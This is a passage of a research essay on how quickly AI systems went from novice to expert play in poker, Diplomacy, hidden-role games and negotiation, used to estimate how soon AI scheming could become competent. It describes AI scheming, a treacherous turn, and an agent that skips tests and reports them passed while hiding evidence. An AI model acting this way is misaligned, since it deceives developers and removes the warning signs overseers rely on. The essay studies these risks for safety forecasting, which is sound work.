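# How fast AI systems moved from novice to expert play in bluffing and social-deception games, and what that says about the timing of competent scheming

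## What is being timed, and why games are used to time it

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. Skill at scheming presumably comes in degrees. One system might skip the tests its user asked for, report that they passed, and leave a log that shows they were skipped. A later system might do the same without leaving any evidence. The forecasting question is how long it would take AI systems to go from crude scheming to competent scheming.

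The time between crude and competent scheming matters because developers can learn from crude cases. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that if a system pursued the wrong objectives but could not hide them, people might easily detect and correct the problem. Developers can also use such cases to see which kinds of training produce the behaviour, test monitors on real examples, and show transcripts to doubtful colleagues. Once systems scheme competently, these examples stop appearing, and developers get no clear sign of the reason. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that training that makes visible misbehaviour disappear may have removed the scheming or taught the model to conceal it, and both outcomes look the same from outside. An interval of ten years would allow many rounds of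 detection and repair, while one of six months might be barely longer than it takes to train and release a single model.

There may also be no crude phase to learn from. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI system cooperates while it is weak, so that its operators have less reason to shut it down or alter it, and acts on its own values only when nobody can stop it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. LessWrong's wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* records both positions and the nickname of Goertzel's scenario, the "sordid stumble". Stuart Armstrong and a co-author described the stumble, in which a beginner at lying lies transparently and people catch it, and then argued against it. They imagine a company that trains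 a system to pick news stories that readers will label unbiased. Because readers can only label stories by how unbiased they appear, the system learns to produce that appearance from the first day and gradually gets better at it, without ever telling a clumsy first lie. The example is some way from scheming, since the system conceals no aim, but it weakens the assumption that beginners at manipulation give themselves away.

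In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Tom Davidson expects that scheming would leave evidence if it existed. He adds that weak schemers that simply cooperated would still be useful, because developers could use them to build tests and tools for reading a model's internal workings, and so catch schemers in the next generation of models. If he is right, how long schemers stay weak matters even if nobody sees them tell a clumsy lie in that time.

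### Scheming, strategic deception, bluffs and lies

Published definitions of scheming vary in strictness. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) requires only covert misalignment, and uses "scheming-related" for behaviour that falls short of this, such as an agent openly departing from its developers' intentions. Balesni and colleagues add that the system must be strategic, making multi-step plans rather than just reacting. The guidelines for human annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026) require a long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power. Carlsmith (2023) uses the narrowest definition in *Scheming AIs*, where schemers are systems that perform well in training as a means to power later. He distinguishes them from systems that only pretend to be better aligned than they are.

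The choice of definition affects when scheming is said to have begun. A coding agent that hides a skipped test arguably meets the loosest definition but certainly fails Carlsmith's. The broad sense is more useful for a question about timing because it includes the crude early cases that need dating, few of which would meet Carlsmith's definition. Whether existing systems scheme even in the broad sense is disputed. OpenAI reports behaviour consistent with it in controlled tests, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is sceptical that such studies settle the matter.

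Ability and inclination need separating too. Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product:

P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

Records of play are evidence about the first factor alone, because the rules of these games reward deception and everyone at the table expects it. Even the first factor has parts that no card game tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists misalignment, goal-directedness, and situational awareness as the conditions that make scheming possible. Situational awareness means that the system knows a good deal about its own situation and about how people are evaluating it, and a program could play perfect poker without any.

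Games and scheming both involve strategic deception, which is acting or speaking so that another party forms a false belief, because that belief serves one's goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assures a user there is strong clinical evidence for a supplement. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned to agree with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief advances. The sentence is the same in every case, but only the model with the objective is deceiving strategically. Shi and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose what to say on that basis. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) counts deception as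 strategic if it varies with rewards, incentives or instructions, which is easier to test in practice.

A poker program meets that criterion, since its bluffs change with the size of the pot. Whether it meets the stricter one is less clear, because the program may hold little more than a table of how often to bet each hand, and the table need not represent an opponent as misled. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid this problem by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than truth, with no claim about what the deceiver believes or wants. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also doesn't require intent, but it does require a reliable causal chain from signal to false belief to action to gain, which excludes errors that happen to be beneficial. Under either definition, game programs can deceive,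 so it makes sense to ask how well they do it.

Bluffs, lies and concealed aims are easy to confuse. A bluff is an action within the rules that misrepresents one's position, as when a poker player with a poor hand bets heavily, without asserting anything, in the hope that someone with a better hand folds. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines condition by condition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring may deceive people, but she has not lied to them, because she has made no statement. Misleading someone with a true statement is not lying either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully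 replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but omits that she went out with him the night before.

Scheming means pursuing a concealed aim over many steps, and it can go on for long stretches without a bluff or a lie. OpenAI's illustration is a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks, so that from outside he looks like a lawful trader who does better. Most of what he does on most days may well be ordinary trading. His difficulty is keeping all his records consistent with one another for months, when auditors may open any of them. A bluff lasts one hand and a lie can be over in a sentence, so skill at either is at best one component of skill at scheming.

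### Games as a reference class

Reference-class forecasting means predicting one case from the recorded outcomes of similar cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind it after finding that people who plan from the details of their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration. The forecaster instead starts from how a set of similar past cases (the reference class) turned out, and only then adjusts for whatever is peculiar to the new one. For example, a city planning a tram line would look up how late other cities' tram lines opened. But every case belongs to many classes. One could group competent scheming with deceptive games, with all board and card games, with other skills that language models have picked up, or with human fraud. These classes might give quite different forecasts, and there is no statistical rule for choosing the right one.

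Deceptive games are a practical way to time AI progress. Their rules stay fixed, so a program from the 1980s and one from this year can face the same problem. Success is measured in wins, chips or points, so nobody has to judge how good a deception was. Programs can also be compared with human experts, and in poker the records go back decades. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, calls games an objective proving ground whose difficulty rises with the level of competition, and adds that a game like Werewolf lets researchers probe a model's capacity for deception without the stakes of real use. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind introducing the company's own benchmark, but the point about difficulty barely depends on that, because better opponents make a harder test.

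Scheming is harder to time than game play because nobody keeps score, there is no human champion at deceiving AI developers, and a fully successful case leaves no record. Games avoid these problems, but there is some reason to distrust them as a guide to scheming. Researchers chose these games partly because they looked tractable, which would tend to make the intervals short. The human players also know that their opponents may be deceiving them, while a developer who reads a model's report on its own work may not be expecting deception at all.

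### The four domains

Most AI research on poker concerns Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the hand and anything already bet), call (match the current bet) or raise it. The best five-card hand wins the pot, unless all players but one have folded, in which case the remaining player wins without having to show any cards. Heads-up hold'em has two players. The six-player game has the same rules, but a bluffer may have to make several opponents fold. Limit rules fix the size of bets, while no-limit rules let players bet all the chips in front of them.

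Poker players can calculate when a bluff is profitable and how often to bluff. If the pot holds P chips on the last round and a player with a worthless hand bets B, the bluff gains P if the opponent folds and loses B if the opponent calls. It is profitable on average when the opponent folds more than B/(P + B) of the time, which is half the time for a bet the size of the pot. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B. If the bettor's other hands all win, calling breaks even when bluffs make up B/(P + 2B) of the bets, or one third for a pot-sized bet. An opponent can't exploit a player who bluffs at that rate, even by knowing the rate exactly, without also knowing which bets are bluffs.

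Bluffing in poker is a rather limited kind of deception. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises a theory by the military strategists Bell and Whaley, which divides deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". A single bluff shows something false, but well-balanced poker consists mostly of hiding. Poker tests bluffing through actions, and players don't have to make promises or keep a story consistent.

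In **Diplomacy**, seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and move armies and fleets to capture supply centres. A player who holds 18 of the 34 centres wins outright. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place needs support from a second unit, which often belongs to a neighbour. In full-press Diplomacy, players therefore negotiate in private before they move, then write their orders in secret. All orders take effect at once, and no promise is binding. In no-press Diplomacy, players exchange no messages and can mislead one another only through their moves.

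Full-press Diplomacy tests how well a player can use false promises. Shi and colleagues put promises in a separate category, "future commitments", and treat insincere ones as possible only for a system with goals. Deceiving other players this way depends partly on timing, because a player who breaks a promise too early has to find new allies.

In **hidden-role games**, also known as social deduction games, an informed minority hides among the other players. In Werewolf, also played as Mafia, the werewolves know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill a villager, and each day the survivors argue and vote someone out. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win if they survive until they equal the villagers in number. Avalon replaces the killing with missions that hidden traitors can sabotage. One loyal player, Merlin,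 knows who the traitors are and must steer the others without giving himself away, since the traitors can still win at the end by naming him. In the video game Among Us, crew members move around a map doing tasks while impostors kill them out of sight, and an alibi has to fit where people were.

These games test whether a player can tell a spoken lie about who they are and keep it up under questioning. A werewolf who claims to be a villager wants the others to believe it, so the claim is a lie by the traditional definition, even though everyone agreed to the rules beforehand. Of the four domains, this one is the closest to having a concealed aim. But the rules assign the aim, the game ends within an hour or so, and the villagers know from the start that someone has that aim.

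**Negotiation** games have different rules in different studies. Typically two parties divide some items or settle a price, and each has private information, such as what an item is worth to it or the worst price it would accept. They exchange offers and arguments, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing or some fallback. The usual deceptions are misstating one's limit and feigning interest in a worthless item to trade it away later. Negotiation therefore tests how well a player misrepresents what it wants. But a negotiator can also do well honestly, by finding trades that suit both sides, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill at deception than a run of wins as a werewolf.

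### Specialised programs and general language models

Two kinds of AI system play these games. Engineers build and train specialised programs for a single game or family of games. A general language model learns from broad text and plays from a prompt that gives the rules and the position, without training specific to that game. Kelly draws the contrast in chess, where the specialised engine Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second and a language model relies on pattern recognition to narrow the search. A specialised program can also include a language model. Meta's Cicero combined one with a planning program, and it counts as specialised because Meta trained it to play Diplomacy.

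The novice-to-expert interval is the time from the first system at weak human level to the first that matches or beats experts in a sound test. For specialised programs, it measures how long a fairly small group of researchers needed to solve one problem, including any years when interest or money was short. For general models, it measures how fast broad ability grows, with the game as one sample of that ability. The record for general models covers only a few years, and its starting point is odd because a model may have read many poker manuals before it plays a hand.

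If scheming comes, it will probably come from general models, or agents that run on them, rather than from a program trained to scheme. Their record in these games is therefore the closer analogue, although specialised programs have a longer one. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because when a poker program reaches a given level is no guide to when a chatbot will. However, developers also train general models by rewarding them for success at tasks. If some of those tasks happened to reward concealment, progress at scheming might look more like that of a specialised program under direct pressure to improve.

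## How to fix the dates of "novice" and "expert"

The dates when AI systems reached novice and expert play can shift by decades depending on how those terms are defined. Four levels of play help keep the definitions consistent across games. At *legal play*, a system follows the rules and sometimes deceives. At *casual level*, it does as well as someone who plays now and then. At *expert level*, it competes evenly with very good players. At *proven superiority*, it beats them by a margin too large to put down to luck.

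A game log is enough to establish legal play if it contains bluffs, false promises or lies. It should contain several, because a system can deceive by accident, as when a poker model bets heavily because it has misread its cards. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at poker for a company that makes poker training software, and found that even the best one misread about 2% of its own hands.

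Dating when a program reached casual level requires games against ordinary people, which researchers rarely arrange. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a comparison of AI systems with people in five areas, reports that developers tested poker programs almost only against professionals and other programs.

Dating expert level requires independent evidence that the opponents are good. This evidence is easier to find for popular competitive games, a point that *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes about the strategy video game StarCraft. Other studies use a weaker standard for "expert". In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited 33 poker players who described themselves as professionals, and only 11 finished the 3,000 hands requested.

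To prove that a program is better than experts, the confidence interval for its winning margin (the range of true margins compatible with the results) must lie wholly above zero. To show that it plays at expert level, the interval must be narrow. In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to four top specialists by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls it a statistical tie. That label understates the loss, because professionals consider about half that margin sizable. To show parity, a match must rule out a deficit that experts would care about, which takes roughly as many hands as proving an equally large advantage. Records therefore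 tend to jump from programs that lose to experts to programs that beat them.

The interval starts at weak human level, which lies somewhere between legal play and casual level. Counting from the first legal play therefore gives the longest possible interval, and counting from the first documented casual-level play gives the shortest.

### Five intervals from other tasks

In October 2020 AI Impacts published five short studies that used this method to measure how long AI systems took to move between human levels. They cover chess (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*), draughts (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), image classification (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*), Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and StarCraft (Korzekwa,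 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

| Task | Beginner level | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human's | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956, at the latest 1961 | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | over 30 years |
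| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs) | 2012: a program beats the median of five volunteers | 2015: a program beats a practised annotator | 3 years |

The evidence for the start dates is weak. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that cites no source, and the StarCraft date comes from private conversations with people who write programs for the game. The early draughts program appeared on television in 1956, and its demonstration to IBM's shareholders reportedly raised the share price by fifteen points. AI Impacts takes this as a weak sign that the program could play. Early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings.

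The end dates have better sources but represent different levels of play. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which would make the chess interval 40 years. AI Impacts ended the interval nine years later, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 against Kasparov's 2851, because winning a match doesn't show that the machine was the stronger player overall. The draughts study accepts weaker evidence. The champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with the program Chinook and then withdrew because he was ill, which showed only that Chinook had reached expert level. Korzekwa's table labels the StarCraft end point "superhuman", but he claims only a broadly high professional level in the text. A 5–0 win over one professional supports the more modest wording, and even that depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than a person can.

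In ImageNet, the "trained human" was a single annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats that rate as average human performance, and sets beginner level at about twice that rate and superhuman level at half of it. By this measure, AI went from beginner to superhuman in four years, from 2013 to 2017. Treating the annotator as trained or as average gives similar answers because progress was so fast.

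The definitions of "novice" and "expert" matter more in fields where progress was slower. In limit hold'em, the starting point could be the first serious program in 1983 or the first "better than average" one in 1997, and the endpoint could be a win over professionals in 2008 or an essentially unbeatable strategy in 2015. The interval could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 32 years. Counting from the first attempt tends to give the longest interval, because first attempts often come years before anyone documents even weak play. Go programs date from 1968, for instance, but Grace could establish only that they had passed beginner level by 1987.

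### Is the human range wide or narrow?

Some researchers expected AI systems to pass from ordinary to outstanding human ability much faster than this. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a mouse and a chimpanzee differ far more in brain structure and ability than an average person and Einstein do. An AI system that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day.

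Alexander had found this convincing, partly because of Go. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 one had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. He changed his mind about the evidence after seeing Katja Grace's data, which showed that programs in field after field had taken decades to go from mediocre to outstanding human play. He then looked for an explanation.

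Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations keep appearing, so people vary a lot in ability however hard it would be to improve the human brain, just as breaking a random part makes a machine worse however hard the machine was to design. Alexander thought this left the much larger gap between mice and people unexplained. He also considered that brains did not evolve for chess, so the worst human players may be almost as bad as it is possible to be, and the human range would then cover nearly the whole scale. Driving is a problem for this idea because it relies on sight and movement, which brains did evolve for, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Another possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, which averages out to somewhere in the human range, though Alexander was surprised that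 this would happen so often. He ended up taking seriously the idea that people differ from one another by about as much as an average person differs from a mouse.

The data fit a wide range better, at least for board games, but they don't rule out fast progress near the top. Go programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to champion, but only months to go from a first win over a professional to a win over Lee Sedol. Which interval is the better comparison for scheming depends on how good the first crude schemers are. If they are already similar to club players, most of the long interval has passed.

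Calendar years can also mislead. A reader of the essay pointed out that early chess programs searched every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, so exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady gain in depth. If computing power doubled every two years, there were about 25 doublings in the 49 years for chess. If it doubled every six months, the same growth would take about 12 years.

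### Luck in poker

To establish expert level or proven superiority in poker, researchers have to separate skill from luck. Provost and colleagues put the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand. To measure luck, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had a program play a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against itself. The result of a hand had a standard deviation of 25.962 chips, or about 13 big blinds at 2 chips each. That is about 260 times the professionals' win rate per hand.

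After *n* hands, the standard error of the average result is 13/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so an observed edge of 0.05 is distinguishable from zero when

1.96 × 13/√n < 0.05, or n > (1.96 × 13/0.05)² ≈ 260,000 hands.

A player whose true edge is exactly 5 bb/100 would still fail this test about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the observed edge as to raise it. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 530,000 hands, which comes from replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula.

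Even these figures may be too low for research matches, which commonly start each hand with 200 big blinds rather than the 100 used in this experiment, allowing bigger pots. Moravčík and colleagues report a raw win of 49.2 bb/100 over 44,852 hands, a little more than four standard errors from zero. That implies a standard deviation between 20 and 26 big blinds per hand, and at 26 the minimum rises from 260,000 hands to about a million. By comparison, four professionals played 80,000 hands over two weeks in the Claudico match.

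Duplicate deals remove some of the luck. Two programs can play each deal twice, swapping seats in between, as they did in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In an example from *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), Alice holds the ace and king of spades against Bob's two and seven of hearts, and then they swap cards and replay the deal. People would remember the deal, so each human in the Claudico match had a partner in another room who played the computer's cards while the computer played the human's. Ganzfried imagines a human who wins $5,000 with two aces against the computer's two kings, while the human's partner loses $10,000 with the kings against the computer's aces. Judging by the first hand alone, the human seems to have played better, but the computer won $5,000 over the two hands.

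Duplicate deals help only modestly, because they don't remove the luck in the players' own choices. A good player bluffs at random, and some bluffs run into strong hands. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, combined duplicate deals with averaging over all the hands an opponent could have held, and narrowed their confidence intervals by only about 20%.

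Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, also corrects for choices made by any player whose strategy is known. Suppose a program bets half the time and checks half the time in some position, and that betting is worth an estimated 3 big blinds and checking 1. The position is then worth 2 before the program chooses. If it bets, AIVAT subtracts 1 from the final result, and if it checks, AIVAT adds 1. The method corrects for each card dealt in the same way. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are wrong, so poor estimates remove less luck but don't bias the result toward either player. In Burch and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation fell from 13 big blinds to about 4, which reduces the number of hands needed from 260,000 to roughly 25,000.

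How much AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed depends on the estimates it uses and on the players. Provost and colleagues say the reduction is tenfold, while *PokerSkill* (2026) reports about thirtyfold for the same company's system, which makes 5,000 hands equivalent to 150,000. With a raw standard deviation of 13 big blinds, 5,000 hands would leave a margin of error of about 11 bb/100 after a tenfold reduction and 7 after a thirtyfold one. Such a test can show that a language model loses heavily, but it can't distinguish parity from a professional's edge. AIVAT also requires at least one player's betting probabilities. In a match between a person and a language model whose probabilities aren't reported, it can correct only for the cards, and in Burch and colleagues' experiment that reduced the standard deviation by just 18%.

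In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) found a more serious problem. Analysts who choose the estimates after seeing the results can get nearly any answer. Using hands from the tests of Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, Kim and Sandholm fitted estimates under which all 14 players won by more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because players win chips only from each other. With other estimates, they could "prove" both that a player had won and that he had lost. The remedy is to fix the estimates before the match. This matters for dating because Pluribus finished its match against five humans with fewer chips than it started with, and came out ahead only after AIVAT's corrections. Kim and Sandholm, the second of whom helped build Pluribus, accept the original result as correct.

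### Winning matches and being hard to beat

A program can win its matches despite large weaknesses if its opponents don't find them. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against a random opponent but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. Exploitability measures this weakness as the average amount a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In two-player poker, it is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

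*Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes calculating exploitability exactly as barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em and intractable for no-limit. Lisý and Bowling therefore built an opponent that gives a lower bound on exploitability. It uses the program's betting probabilities to infer from each bet which cards the program is likely to hold, then picks the action that would do best if nobody bet again. The three leading programs in the 2016 computer competition had finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) of one another. The two that Lisý and Bowling could test each lost more than 300 bb/100 to this opponent, compared with the 75 bb/100 a player would lose by folding every hand.

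The same opponent failed to beat Moravčík and colleagues' program, DeepStack, though a cleverer one might succeed. *Approximate exploitability* proposes another approach, which is to train a new program to beat the old one and measure how much training it needs.

Human experts can't see a program's betting probabilities, so an exploitable program may well beat them over a match. Results against experts are therefore the right evidence for dating expert level, provided the experts have time to look for weaknesses. A match against a fixed program is weaker evidence. The opponent in Provost and colleagues' benchmark plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust, so it exposes plainly losing moves but not a habit of bluffing too often or too rarely.

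### Ratings and roles

Many newer tests have language models play one another and report Elo ratings. The Elo system, which comes from chess, predicts a player's score from the difference D between two ratings:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of 64%. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. A model at the top of such a list may therefore still be a novice. Lisý and Bowling make the same complaint about tournaments between poker programs, which can only show how the programs compare with each other.

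Games against people can tie the list to human ability. Grace makes this link for Go. A version of AlphaGo from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May. If the May version could win even slightly more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half against him. This assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, which is reasonable in Go but less so in games where players exploit each other's habits. The chess end date needs a similar assumption, because machines and humans were rated on separate lists.

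In hidden-role games, the two sides also seldom have equal chances, so a player's win rate depends partly on which roles they get. Suppose werewolves win 70% of games between equally skilled players. A player who is a werewolf in eight games out of ten will win 62% of them on average, while an equally skilled player who is a werewolf in only two will win 38%. Organisers can give every player each role equally often, or they can adjust the ratings. In the Elo formula, a 70% to 30% advantage corresponds to 147 points, which are added to the werewolves' rating before calculating the expected score. Burch and colleagues handle seats in poker similarly, treating the seat as one more chance event with its own correction.

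Even a fair overall rating mixes two skills, because villagers win by catching liars and werewolves win by lying. A model could reach expert level overall mainly by being good at catching liars. To find when models reached a given level of skill at deception, we need their results as werewolves alone, against villagers of known strength.

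## Dating poker: specialised programs from 1984 to 2019

Expert bluffing is largely a matter of how often to bluff, and the break-even rates given earlier for a single bet are enough to build a small example. On the last round of betting, with P chips in the pot, one player (the bettor) has either the best possible hand or a worthless one. The other player (the caller) has a hand in between and can't tell which hand the bettor has. The bettor always bets B chips with the winning hand. With the worthless hand, the bettor can either bluff by betting the same amount or check (pass without betting).

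With a pot of P and a bet of B, calling breaks even when bluffs make up B/(P + 2B) of the bets. The caller should call every bet if the bettor bluffs more often than that, and fold every time if the bettor bluffs less often. A bluff breaks even when the caller calls P/(P + B) of the time. If both players keep to these rates, neither can gain by changing, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

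At equilibrium a bluff earns nothing on average, and the gain from bluffing comes from the winning hands. Suppose the bettor gets the winning hand half the time and never bluffs. The caller learns to fold to every bet, so the bettor wins the pot P half the time, averaging 0.5P. If the bettor instead makes a pot-sized bet B with the right share of bluffs, the caller has to call half the bets to keep the bluffs from making money. A winning hand then earns P + B/2 = 1.5P, and the average over all hands rises to 0.75P. Larger bets earn more in this game, because a winning hand earns P + PB/(P + B), which approaches 2P as B grows. With a bet of ten times the pot, 48% of the bets should be bluffs, and the caller should call only one in eleven.

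### How self-play produces bluffs

A whole game of hold'em is too large to solve with this kind of algebra. Moravčík and colleagues count just under 10^14 decision points in two-player limit hold'em and more than 10^160 in two-player no-limit. The programs that reached expert level used self-play to find how often to bluff, keeping a running score called regret for each action. An action's regret is the total amount by which it would have done better than what the player actually did. In regret matching, a player picks each action with a probability proportional to its regret and doesn't pick actions whose regret is negative.

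The method is easy to follow by hand in the one-bet game. In this example, the pot is 100 chips, the bet is 200, and the bettor holds the winning hand half the time. Under the formulas, the caller calls one bet in three, and the bettor bluffs with two out of three worthless hands. The method starts with both players choosing at random.

1. In the first round the caller calls half the time, so a bluff loses 50 chips on average. Checking loses nothing, and the bettor's half-and-half mixture loses 25. Checking therefore gets a regret of +25 and bluffing gets −25. Calling also did worse than folding, so in the second round the bettor never bluffs and the caller never calls.
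2. Against a caller who always folds, a bluff would have won 100 chips. That brings the regret for bluffing to 75, against 25 for checking, so in the third round the bettor bluffs with three worthless hands out of four.
3. From the fourth round the bettor bluffs with every worthless hand. Calling is now profitable, but its regret starts far below zero, and the caller keeps folding until the seventh round. Then the caller suddenly calls 80% of bets, each bluff loses 140 chips on average, and the regret for checking starts to climb again.

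The strategies keep swinging like this, but their averages over all rounds settle at the equilibrium rates. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general result. Over T rounds, a player's regret is

R_T = max over actions *a* of Σ (v_t(a) − v_t(π_t)),

where v_t(a) is what action *a* would have earned in round *t* and v_t(π_t) is what the player's actual mixture earned. Regret matching keeps R_T below a constant times √T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. When both players manage this in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

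Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends the method to games with many decisions. It keeps separate regret totals for every situation that a player can tell apart, such as holding two nines after the opponent has raised twice. In the version described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the program plays out a hand with its current strategies, which are random at first. It then reviews each decision one player made and calculates what the alternatives would have earned, including any further decisions they would have led to. It can do this because it plays every seat and can simulate how each would have responded. It adds the differences to the regret totals, adjusts the probabilities and deals again. Low regret in every situation guarantees low regret in the whole game, so in two-player poker the average strategy approaches equilibrium.

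Bluffs appear in this process because they win chips from earlier versions of the program that folded too often, and they don't become too frequent because later versions call more. The regret tables don't represent what an opponent believes, so expert bluffing of this kind doesn't require a model of another mind. Some of the researchers who built the early programs did not expect this.

### Limit hold'em, from Orac to Cepheus

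The poker player Mike Caro wrote Orac, the first serious poker program. It reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private tests in 1983, but mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody kept an official record. Asher Ellis, in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, places it above a first-time player and below the top professionals, a span that covers most of the range of human skill. Orac is therefore better evidence of when the first serious attempt was made than of when programs reached any particular level of skill.

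The next notable program in Ellis's history was the University of Alberta's Loki, which came 13 years later, in 1997. It played limit hold'em against several opponents at a level "better than average". It estimated its chance of being ahead by counting the hands that would beat, lose to or tie with its own. Loki assumed that opponents always made the best decision for their cards, so it could not profit from their habits. Its developers concluded that future programs would need to model their opponents.

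In 2002 the same university built PsOpti, which approximated an equilibrium instead. Its odd-looking plays left most human opponents in what the researchers called a "cloud of confusion", but its results were mixed. Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting the fact that it never adjusted to him. The researchers took this as further evidence that no program would surpass all human players without opponent modelling. GS1, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built in 2006, also lacked opponent modelling, but it lost to people by an average of only 0.02 bets per hand.

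The next advance was CFR, which Alberta's Polaris used. Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of six in 2008. It adapted a little during play by holding several ready-made strategies and favouring whichever was doing best. Cepheus, which Alberta announced in January 2015, did not adapt to its opponents. It used a variant of CFR that needs less computation and can work through the whole game, and it essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. Calculations showed that even an opponent who knew its entire strategy could win almost nothing from it. Opponent modelling had turned out to be unnecessary, because opponents can gain very little by exploiting a player close enough to equilibrium.

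### No-limit hold'em: from a loss to a win in 20 months

No-limit hold'em was far too large for the same treatment, so researchers had programs solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, give the example of a program that considers only bets in steps of $100 and treats an opponent's bet of $101 as $100. It may also group similar hands, such as king-high and queen-high flushes. According to Moravčík and colleagues, abstraction reduced the game's 10^160 situations to about 10^14, and the lost information is probably why programs trailed human experts.

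Carnegie Mellon's Claudico, which was in this tradition, lost to four specialists in the spring of 2015 by 9.16 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. It made some startling bets, including one of $19,000 to win a pot of $700, which looked absurd to people but was not necessarily a mistake. In the one-bet game, such a bet would be sound if 49% of these bets were bluffs, and the caller should call less than 4% of the time. In a real hand, however, the caller sometimes holds the best cards, and the bettor then loses a lot of money.

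Chess programs can search ahead from the current position without a complete plan for the game, but hidden information breaks this kind of search. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and the second then responds. A program playing first looks one move ahead and assumes that the second player will choose each option a third of the time. Every choice then appears to be worth zero, so the program might play rock every time, and a real opponent would switch to paper. In poker, too, the value of a position depends on how often the program would have reached it with each hand. Earlier programs that recalculated the end of a hand during play handled this by assuming that the opponent was following the program's own plan, which opponents could exploit by following a different one.

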